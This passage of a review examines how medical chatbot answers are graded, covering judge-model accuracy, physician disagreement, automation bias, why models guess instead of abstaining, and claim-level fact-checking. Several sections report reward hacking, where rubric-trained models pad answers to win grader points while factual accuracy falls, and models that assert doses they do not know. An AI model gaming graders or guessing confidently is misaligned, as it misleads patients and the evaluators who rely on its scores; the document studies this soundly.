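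The table gives balanced accuracy on the hard set. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the answer met and its accuracy on criteria the answer did not meet. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% |

The choice of grader matters, and GPT-4.1, the standard grader for HealthBench and LiveMedBench, scores well below the leaders. But o3 had an advantage because it and DeepSeek-R1 set the reference labels for the hard set. People who checked 160 labels from the whole benchmark agreed with 85% of them, so small differences near the top mean little.

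The benchmark would also miss any error that all four judge models overlooked. Pan and colleagues discarded criteria on which the models agreed at once, and treated the models' verdict as correct when they agreed on the second look.

On a sample of easy and hard decisions, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 82.2% when it gave its reasons before deciding. It dropped to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 explained its decisions but had to judge the whole list of criteria at once. In the Reddit test, worked examples with step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemma-3-27B's score from 0.71 to 0.64. The models and tasks differ, but a plausible explanation is that reasoning can help a grader apply a stated requirement without giving it medical facts it doesn't know.

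The same answers can get different scores from different graders. With the whole list in one request and no explanations, GPT-4o scored one model's answers at 80% and GPT-5.1 scored them at 55%. With separate requests and explanations, the scores from three graders ranged only from 62% to 74%.

### What agreement with an expert leaves out

Benchmark developers often defend a model grader by showing that it agrees with experts. In the study by Ismail and colleagues, three model graders agreed with clinicians on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 decisions. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Jiang and colleagues want evaluators to correct for this. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

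kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The clinicians marked 211 of the 552 criteria (38%) as met. A grader that marked the same proportion at random would agree with them about 53% of the time, so the three graders' kappa would be roughly 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians had reconsidered some disputed decisions, but the agreement is still far too high to be due to chance.

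All 552 decisions, however, concern criteria that the clinicians wrote in advance. If every answer had contained ten more false statements that no criterion covered, there would still be 552 decisions, and the agreement could be the same. In the earlier paracetamol example, a physician and a model could agree on all five criteria and both give 0.80 to an answer that recommends a hundredfold overdose. The physician might well notice the dose, but the rubric has no place to record it. High agreement on the listed criteria therefore doesn't show whether a grader notices other errors.

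Ismail and colleagues treat the model graders as a check on the clinicians' marking and leave the final decision to the clinicians. Some other studies report correlation with experts instead of agreement, which Jiang and colleagues consider weaker evidence. If a grader scored every answer 20 points higher than the experts did, its scores would still correlate perfectly with theirs. Two graders can also agree on whether an answer meets a badly designed criterion. *Are We Grading Properly?* points out that physicians may write criteria that are clinically correct but measure the wrong thing. The main model in that audit flagged 65.4% of HealthBench Professional's criteria as misaligned or too rigid.

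### Where physicians disagree

Physicians set the standard for all these comparisons, but they often disagree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether answers met HealthBench's shared criteria. Usually two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases.

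The physicians agreed in more than three quarters of cases, but they marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians marking at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore a little below 0.4, much lower than in the study by Ismail and colleagues. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because that study used one clinician's final decision as the reference and its criteria were far more specific.

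Choosing better or more consistent physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and which criterion they were judging explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and from chance. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

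The wording of the questions had a clearer effect. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, whereas real uncertainty in medical knowledge made no difference. Clearer questions could therefore reduce disagreement, although these problems account for only about 3% of the total variation.

HealthBench's developers report that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. That is a modest standard when physicians split this often on the criteria. It also covers only named criteria, and physicians may disagree at least as much about errors that no criterion names. In the study by Farrow and colleagues, the two reviewers of each pair agreed only 69.2% of the time on whether an error could affect the patient's care, even with the planted errors highlighted.

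### Clinicians shown flawed advice

The American health research agency AHRQ warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI-generated content. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases, with recommendations from GPT-4o available for each. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

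Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages probably understate how far a wrong recommendation misled the physicians who read it. Half of the flawed group's recommendations were sound, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT. But the comparison group had good advice, so part of the difference may come from missing that help rather than from being misled. The trial can't separate the two effects because no group worked unaided.

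*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study that did have a baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of the 223 health professionals in the study to below that baseline. The review adds that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to accept wrong output, and that people rely more on a system when its output is harder to check. Both problems apply to subtle confabulations, which take expertise to recognise and effort to verify.

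Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were ratings on a standard scale, with no prose. According to the review, fluent text could plausibly make people even more trusting, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

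People can be good at catching errors in other settings. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence odd, and a clinician who was present knows what was said. Someone grading a chatbot's answer has neither advantage when the false statement reads naturally. The same review notes that omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

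All the experiments with wrong advice tested people who were trying to diagnose a patient or read a scan. Physicians who grade answers may catch more errors, because they are looking for faults and do not depend on the answer to solve a case. But their task can also be harder, because a long answer contains many claims and the error may be in one that has little to do with the main diagnosis.

### Whether a stronger grader with search would do better

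If people overlook errors and small models approve them, a stronger model that can look up facts might outperform both. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists reports that models already outperform physicians at diagnosis and treatment recommendations, though giving advice is a different task from finding mistakes in it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of grading in which a panel of language models agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). Such a comparison can show that models grade like clinicians, but not that they find errors clinicians miss, because it treats the clinicians' scores as correct.

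The planted errors avoid that problem because the researchers know where each one is. When Farrow and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and another model regrade some of the HealthBench answers, the versions with and without the error still most often got the same score. Their web-search checker flagged about 78% of the errors that had left the score unchanged, but it also flagged 55.3% of the corresponding original passages.

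That second figure is a serious problem in ordinary use, where most claims are true. If one passage in twenty were false and the checker kept the same two rates, a physician would have to investigate about fifteen flags to find each real error. The true ratio could be better, because some of the flagged originals may have been wrong. A checker with more reliable medical sources would also probably raise fewer false alarms.

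No physicians searched the same answers for unmarked errors, so the experiment cannot show whether the checker finds more than they would. A direct comparison would give physicians and a grader with search access the same mix of sound and altered answers, with no errors marked, and count the errors and false alarms each side reported.

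## Why do strong models assert what they do not know?

Language models often state a drug dose they do not know, whereas a physician who has forgotten it can say so or look it up. Researchers have proposed several reasons. One is that tests and training give credit for lucky guesses and none for admitting ignorance. Another is that rubrics used in training reward covering more ground and hardly penalise errors. Researchers have tested both ideas by retraining small models. Two other suspected causes are training on human preferences and training for step-by-step reasoning, but the evidence for those comes mostly from comparing finished models, which differ in many other ways.

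### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, begin with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that even error-free text leads to errors, by comparing writing with the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. Roughly:

share of outputs that are errors ≥ 2 × share of statements misclassified

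If a fact follows no pattern, as with a stranger's birthday, a model can only guess which statements about it are true. The misclassification rate is then near one half, and the error rate can approach one. This result assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones and that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often things occur in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. By the same logic, a model should be less likely to misstate a standard dose that appears in thousands of texts than a dose that appears in a single case report.

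A model that answered "I don't know" to every such question would make no errors, so pretraining doesn't explain why finished assistants still guess. For that, Kalai and colleagues blame scoring. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and an abstention earns nothing. A model with probability q of being right can then expect this score from answering:

expected score = q − (1 − q)k

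Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining, and deducts k points for a wrong answer. A model with probability q of being right gets a higher expected score by answering than by abstaining only if q is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). Most tests set k at zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. To make abstaining the better choice when the model's confidence is below t, the test has to deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

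| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 40% confidence | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.40 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score it below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The researchers want existing benchmarks to state a confidence target and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, so that a model can adjust to them. For the 75% target, they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.

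None of the ten is medical, but a medical rubric can create the same incentive. If a criterion gives five points for the right dose and nothing penalises a wrong one, a guess with a 40% chance of being right earns two points on average, while leaving out the dose earns none. Rubrics can also reward caution. Jiang and colleagues list context-awareness among the qualities HealthBench scores, so an answer may earn points for asking a question first.

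A penalty also works only if the grader detects the error. In the planted-error experiment by Farrow and colleagues, GPT-4.1 recognised only 31% of wrong doses, even when given a criterion to check for them. At that detection rate, a nominal penalty of 3 points deducts only 0.93 points on average. Guessing then raises the expected score from 48% confidence upwards, instead of 75%, even if missed errors earn no points.

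### Changing the reward

Several research groups have tested the incentive with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *KARL* (2026), a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for anything else made a model more accurate but eliminated abstention, leaving a high rate of hallucination. *TruthRL* (2025) explains that when a wrong answer and an "I don't know" earn the same reward, training favours neither. When abstention earned a reward halfway between those for right and wrong answers, the model abstained more often on one group of questions as training went on and less often on another, so it had not simply learned to refuse.

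*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewarding models for answering "I don't know" on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. But it answered only about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with possibly as many as 67.5% before. A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on every question at the same reward.

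*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with full reward for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. The model had rarely abstained before, but after training it abstained on 55.2% of questions in a trivia test and 27.5% in a hard science test. Abstaining every time would have maximized its expected reward. According to the paper, the model kept its confident correct answers because doing so changed its behaviour least while still earning full reward.

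These experiments make a good case that rewards without credit for abstention cause guessing. But the models that answered the medical questions are tiny by current standards, and the tests mostly require one short fact as the answer. The medical experiment failed on open-ended questions because the model almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there were almost no such answers to reinforce. Kalai and colleagues also claim more broadly that hallucination persists because developers build models to do well on leaderboards. No experiment here tests that claim, and a developer could train a model with one scoring rule and have it evaluated with another.

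Their remedy has had poor results too. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models in the prompt how large the penalty for a wrong answer would be. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, which is reasonable, but they kept answering even when their confidence was too low to justify it. On two very hard tests, their average scores became negative. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train a model with varying confidence targets in its prompts. Hallucination rates changed little from one target to the next.

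Training can also overshoot, as it did with Granite. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares each answer with the others in its group, so if every answer is "I don't know", they all get the same reward and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents a theory of such collapses as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' programme. Kalai and colleagues' arithmetic identifies the best policy, but training may not reach it.

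### Rubrics as training rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) proposed using a rubric score as the training reward for medical advice, which has no answer key. Programs such as OpenRubrics and RubricHub make it practical to give each of thousands of training questions its own rubric.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, examines what a model learns from such a reward. Their procedure repeats four steps:

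1. The model writes 16 answers to a question.
2. A grading model applies that question's rubric.
3. A formula adds the points for positive criteria met to the points for negative criteria avoided, and divides by all the points in the rubric.
4. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

The formula gives 22 of 26 points, or 0.85, on the five criteria of the earlier paracetamol example, whether the answer recommends 500 mg or 50,000 mg. Training on this score would therefore not favor the safe dose.

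Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions with RubricHub's criteria. One run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the grading.

With the weak grader, much of the apparent progress was false. Early in training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. The grader typically accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted an answer that only matched the general topic. With the strong grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

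Better grading did not solve the other problem. The three checkers compared the model's answers from before and after training with the strong grader. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
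|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics are probably the reason. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the grader to check correctness carried 3.6%. No criterion had negative points. The trained model met slightly more of the correctness criteria than the original (39.1% against 36.2%), so the rubric scores did not show the decline that the same judges saw when they graded without the rubrics.

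The model's HealthBench score also rose during training, from 0.21 to 0.31, even though the judges' rating of factual correctness on HealthBench questions fell from 4.78 to 4.36. This decline was milder, seemingly because the HealthBench answers grew much less in length. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest it was milder because HealthBench has more criteria that penalise faults, but that can't be the reason, since the model was trained on RubricHub's criteria and the judges rated the answers without a rubric.

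The trained model may not have become less accurate sentence by sentence. The rating scale counts false claims, and the trained model's answers to the medical questions were nearly three times as long. Answers that met more of the presence criteria contained more false claims, but the *share* of claims that were false was no higher. A reader of the longer answer still meets more false claims. The judges also had instructions to rate an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is defensible for medicine, but it favours the original model.

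The effect of the grader is the best-tested part of this study because the runs differed only in which grader they used. In GPT-5.4's ratings, the strong grader cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. The explanation based on missing penalties is still an inference, since nobody trained a comparison model with penalties added. Each configuration also had only one training run, and the judges were models, not physicians.

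Other researchers are trying to make rubric rewards harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random subset of the criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. Hiding criteria may stop a model from tailoring its answers to them, but it can't penalise an error that no criterion covers.

### Exam questions with no right answer

In *KARL*, the reward made a model stop abstaining during training. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 finished models were also reluctant to abstain, using questions from two medical exam collections and the journal *JAMA*'s clinical challenges. It replaced the correct option with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", so every remaining medical option was wrong. Fifteen of the models were open, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o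 and GPT-5.2.

When the *JAMA* cases offered three wrong answers and "None of the above", GPT-4o chose "None of the above" about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50%, and otherwise they picked a wrong answer. GPT-5.2's rate fell to 25% when the option read "I don't know" and to 20% when it read "I need assistance". Random choice would give 25%, but several open models, including all four Gemma 3 models, chose even "None of the above" less often than that. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would do no worse than chance, so these models seem to avoid the option.

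Guo and colleagues call the gap between two rates the humility deficit:

humility deficit = accuracy when the right answer is present − abstention rate when it is absent

The deficit generally grew with model size, for example from the 1-billion to the 27-billion Gemma model. The paper calls this an inversion of the usual scaling laws, but part of it follows from how the deficit is defined. A model that picks at random among four options scores 25% on both accuracy and abstention, so its deficit is zero even though it is only guessing. If a larger model scores 80% on accuracy and 50% on abstention, its deficit is 30 points even though it abstains twice as often. The results therefore show that abstention generally does not keep up with accuracy as models grow. The paper's discussion also says that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all the models, which contradicts the paper's own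 results for "None of the above".

In another test, the models could choose either "None of the above" or "I don't know". On average, they chose "I don't know" in only 5% to 9% of cases, depending on the question set, and a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Guo and colleagues add that offering "I don't know" can increase wrong answers, but the effect was inconsistent. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its wrong choices rose by 3% on the *JAMA* cases and fell by 2% on MedQA, a set of American licensing questions. Each set had only 400 questions, so changes that small could easily be due to chance.

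Guo and colleagues attribute the reluctance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer and may teach it to go along with a flawed question. They did not test this by comparing models before and after such training. Practice on exams in which one option is always right could also produce the same behaviour. The closest comparison is a pair of OpenAI charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint, in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. The charts cover only one model, from 2023, and measure confidence, not willingness to abstain.

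### New findings that change too much

A model can also be overconfident about what a new finding means. The 750 questions on belief updating described earlier come from McCoy and colleagues (2025), who adapted the script concordance test, an exam format from medical education. Answers rate how a new finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). If a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung and then learns that the patient wears glasses, the right answer is 0.

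PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, reports ten models' scores for agreement with the expert panels. OpenAI's o3 led with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%, o1-preview with 58.2% and DeepSeek R1 with 55.5%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. Giving weight to an irrelevant detail can lead a model to make an unsupported inference.

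McCoy and colleagues suspect that training for step-by-step reasoning makes this worse, because the reasoning models overused the extreme ratings. The scores are mixed: the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 did worse than GPT-4o, but o3, also a reasoning model, did best. The models also differ in size, data and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence*, used intensive-care records to test what sways a model's risk estimates. When they raised the earlier estimate shown to the models from 10% to 90% and kept the current evidence fixed, the new estimates rose by 26.2 percentage points. Some movement is sensible if the earlier estimate carries information. But when seeing an earlier judgement changed a model's estimate, it more often made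 the estimate worse than better. The models also responded more strongly to signs that a patient's breathing was deteriorating than to matching signs of improvement. The experiment does not show which part of training is responsible.

### Evidence that reasoning and newer training help

Reasoning removes some errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spells the word out and reliably counts one. Guo and colleagues had each model they tested answer both with and without written reasoning, which is a cleaner test than comparing different models. Reasoning raised the rate of choosing "None of the above" by an average of 2.4 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the question set, while accuracy hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning itself makes models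 overconfident, although *training* a model to reason could still have that effect.

Newer models also tend to do better. GPT-5.2 rejected a set of wrong options more often than GPT-4o. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that announced the results of the 29-case study by Rao and colleagues, reported overall scores ranging from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. Those scores measure clinical performance, not hallucination, but developers also report falling hallucination rates.

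A model that makes fewer errors is not necessarily better at judging when to abstain. It may make fewer errors because it knows more, yet still guess whenever it doesn't know the answer. Much newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, still gave too many firm answers in the hospital-record tests by Chatrath and colleagues.

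## How do measures that check each claim against outside evidence work?

In the earlier paracetamol example, a dose of 50,000 mg left the rubric score unchanged because no criterion mentioned the dose. A claim-level check examines each claim in the answer instead of working through a rubric's criteria. It would therefore include the dose, and a search would show that the dose is wrong, even if nobody had foreseen the error.

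The program FActScore introduced the method, and another program, SAFE, extended it to long answers by using a model to search for evidence, according to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026). FActScore dates from 2023, and its developers designed it around checking biographies against Wikipedia. The web-search checker in Farrow and colleagues' planted-error experiment was a simple version of this method.

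### From an answer to an error rate

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) prints the full instructions for one such check, in which the model o3 does all the work:

1. *Split.* o3 lists the factual claims in an answer, up to about 100 of them. Each has to be a single sentence that makes sense alone, with names in place of pronouns. A repeated claim goes on the list once.
2. *Search.* o3 takes the claims in groups of ten, along with the question and the whole answer, and may run up to three web searches per claim.
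3. *Judge.* It marks each claim true, false or unsure and records its evidence. If the first step garbled a claim, an error counts only if the original answer contains it too.
4. *Count.* The verdicts give an error rate.

There are two common rates:

claim-level error rate = false claims ÷ all claims checked

response-level error rate = answers with at least one false claim ÷ all answers

The share of claims that are false and the share of answers that contain a false claim can differ greatly when answers are long. If 2% of a model's claims are false and errors occur independently, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

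| Claims per answer | False claims in 100 answers | Claim-level error rate | Response-level error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 20 | 40 | 2% | 33% |
| 40 | 80 | 2% | 55% |
| 100 | 200 | 2% | 87% |

Real errors tend to cluster, because one misunderstanding can produce several false claims. If the 80 errors in the fourth row were grouped eight to an answer, only 10 of the 100 answers would contain any.

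The response-level rate is closer to the risk a patient faces, because a patient reads the whole answer. But it penalizes long answers, even when nearly all the extra claims are sound. The claim-level rate falls when an answer is padded with true claims. If one of an answer's ten claims is false, its rate is 10%. Adding thirty true but trivial claims lowers the rate to 2.5%, even though the false claim is still there.

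Published figures show the same gap. According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI found that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For GPT-5 Thinking, the figures were 1.1% and 7.3%. The GPT-5 system card counts minor errors in the claim-level rate but not in the response-level rate. If OpenAI kept those definitions for GPT-5.2, the share of its responses with *any* error was probably higher than 5.8%.

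The rates also depend on how developers score claims that the checker can neither confirm nor refute. Some leave them out of the error count, some count each as half an error, and FActScore's method gives credit only for claims that the evidence supports.

### Advice that holds only under conditions

"Michael Collins was a pilot" is easy to check because it is true or false by itself. Medical advice rarely takes that form. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence telling a patient that if some tests are rare or uncommon, the doctors may suggest a specialist who knows them better. FActScore's method split it into three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and "they" may recommend a specialist. The first two claims state the condition as fact, and the third omits it.

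If a claim loses a condition before it is checked, good advice can look false, but an error can also be hidden. For example, "aspirin will ease your child's earache" is dangerous advice because of the risk of Reye's syndrome, but it passes the check if it is shortened to "aspirin eases pain".

Other sentences have no obvious truth value. "Take ibuprofen for your pain" is an instruction, so a checker has to turn it into a statement before looking for evidence. Whether "Ice is good for this situation" is true depends on the situation. "Your pain can be very tiring" is meant to comfort the patient, and there is nothing in medical textbooks to confirm or refute it.

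MedScore is a splitter designed for such text. It gives GPT-4o-mini one sentence at a time, along with the full answer for context and instructions that address each of these faults. Eight worked examples show how to keep the conditions attached. Huang and colleagues compared MedScore with FActScore and with VeriScore, a later program that uses a model trained to pick out checkable claims. They tested all three on 300 answers from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to patients. A language model had first rewritten each answer to explain terms and add sympathy without changing the advice.

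| Splitter | Mean claims per answer | Answers with no claims | Valid claims in three annotated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 0% | 14 of 75 (18.7%) |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 0% | 28 of 39 (71.8%) |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 14.7% | 9 of 10 (90%) |

FActScore produced the most claims, but four fifths of the ones people examined were unusable. Nearly all of VeriScore's claims were usable, but it produced so few that most of an answer would go unchecked. MedScore produced twice as many valid claims as FActScore and three times as many as VeriScore.

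The last column is based on only three answers, and the definition of a valid claim comes from the same list of faults that MedScore's instructions were meant to prevent. A second dataset, of answers that ordinary people wrote on Yahoo, is a fairer test because Huang and colleagues did not develop MedScore on it. VeriScore found no claims in 53.7% of those answers, and MedScore found none in 10.1%. Some of the Yahoo answers probably contain no medical claim.

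Even with better splitting, evaluators still have to choose what to check the claims against. Huang and colleagues tried a model's own knowledge, the doctor's original reply, and a library of medical papers and textbooks. They removed Wikipedia from the library because searches sometimes returned the plots of medical films and television shows. The scores varied a lot with the evidence source, the splitter and the model that judged the claims. For instance, a true explanation that the doctor never gave could fail when checked against the doctor's reply but pass when checked against the library. Scores from different systems of this kind therefore can't be compared, even for the same answers.

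### What developers publish

The best-known medical hallucination figures come from the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. On "HealthBench Hard Hallucinations", OpenAI reported error rates of 1.6% for gpt-5-thinking, 3.6% for the faster gpt-5-main, 12.9% for o3 and 15.8% for GPT-4o, which puts gpt-5-thinking at about one-eighth of o3's rate.

These are failure rates on rubric criteria, not shares of claims. OpenAI explains that the evaluation uses conversations in both HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Consensus, and averages the results that concern hallucination. HealthBench Consensus consists of criteria that physicians agreed on in advance, so errors that no criterion covers do not affect the 1.6%. That figure is good evidence that GPT-5 made fewer of the errors that physicians had expected, but it can't be compared directly with the 1.1% that Aigazine gives for the same model, which is a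 share of claims.

For the same launch, OpenAI used a grading model with web access to check individual claims in answers to questions typical of general ChatGPT use. In this check, gpt-5-thinking's share of claims with errors was 65% lower than o3's, and 78% fewer of its responses had a major error. To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess claims the grader had extracted, and their assessments matched the grader's on 75% of them.

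Agreement of 75% is low for a task in which nearly every claim is true. If only one or two claims in a hundred are false, a grader that approves everything will agree with a careful human about 98% of the time. Either the validation sample contained many more doubtful claims than usual, or the grader and the people flagged very different numbers of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that the people had missed. This is plausible, because readers often overlook errors in fluent text. But OpenAI was inspecting its own grader. The claims also covered every subject that people bring to ChatGPT, so the 75% figure is weak evidence of how well the grader checks drug doses or treatment thresholds.

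In August 2026 OpenAI published results on "High Stakes", a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A model with web access again looks for factual errors, and OpenAI reports both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower. Luna's rates were only about 30% lower on two other sets, one of fact-heavy conversations and one of conversations users had flagged as wrong.

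The reduction across the whole set may not hold for medicine. If a third of the errors were medical and fell by only 20%, while the legal and financial errors fell by 80%, the total would still fall by 60%. OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty and warns that the rates do not measure how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in ordinary use.

One published figure does concern health alone. Dataconomy reports that the rate of health responses flagged for factuality problems in OpenAI's monitoring of live traffic fell by 71% over two months. That could be a fall from 7% to 2% or from 0.7% to 0.2%. Small details of a test can also change published health results. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised the model's HealthBench values 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

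*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper from a Chinese developer, is the most informative source on claim-level error rates in medical answers. It describes a medical model and a measure called HealthBench-Hallu. In this measure, GPT-5 splits each model's HealthBench answers into claims, and a search agent labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. The weighted rate counts a refuted claim as one error and an uncertain claim as half an error. The last column below applies that formula to the published rates.

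| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| Baichuan-M3 without fact-checking in training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
| Baichuan-M2 (earlier model) | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% | 8.4% |

Baichuan says its model has the lowest hallucination rate, which is true of the weighted rate. GPT-5.2-High has slightly fewer refuted claims, so the ranking depends on how much weight uncertain claims get.

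The comparison between the second and third rows matters more. Baichuan trained one version of its model on rubric scores alone, and another on rubric scores minus a deduction for claims that a fact-checker refuted or could not confirm. The deduction nearly halved the share of refuted claims but lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points, so anyone choosing by rubric score would have picked the version with more false claims. However, the fact-checkers used in training and in the final measurement are versions of the same system, so the model may partly have learned to pass that system's checks.

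The developers also foresaw that a model could exploit a claim-level penalty by padding answers with safe, true statements to dilute the errors, or by saying less. To counter padding, they merged claims with nearly the same meaning and gave more weight to claims that closely matched a sentence of the answer. They applied the penalty only to answers that already scored well on the rubric, so that a model could not benefit from saying less.

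Training produced thousands of claims at a time, so to save time the system reused an old verdict when a new claim was similar enough to one it had already checked. *Baichuan-M3* acknowledges that claims with slightly different doses may count as the same claim. The system matched claims by their embeddings, which may differ very little when only a number has changed. The published rates avoid this problem because they come from fresh searches.

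### Sound claims flagged as false

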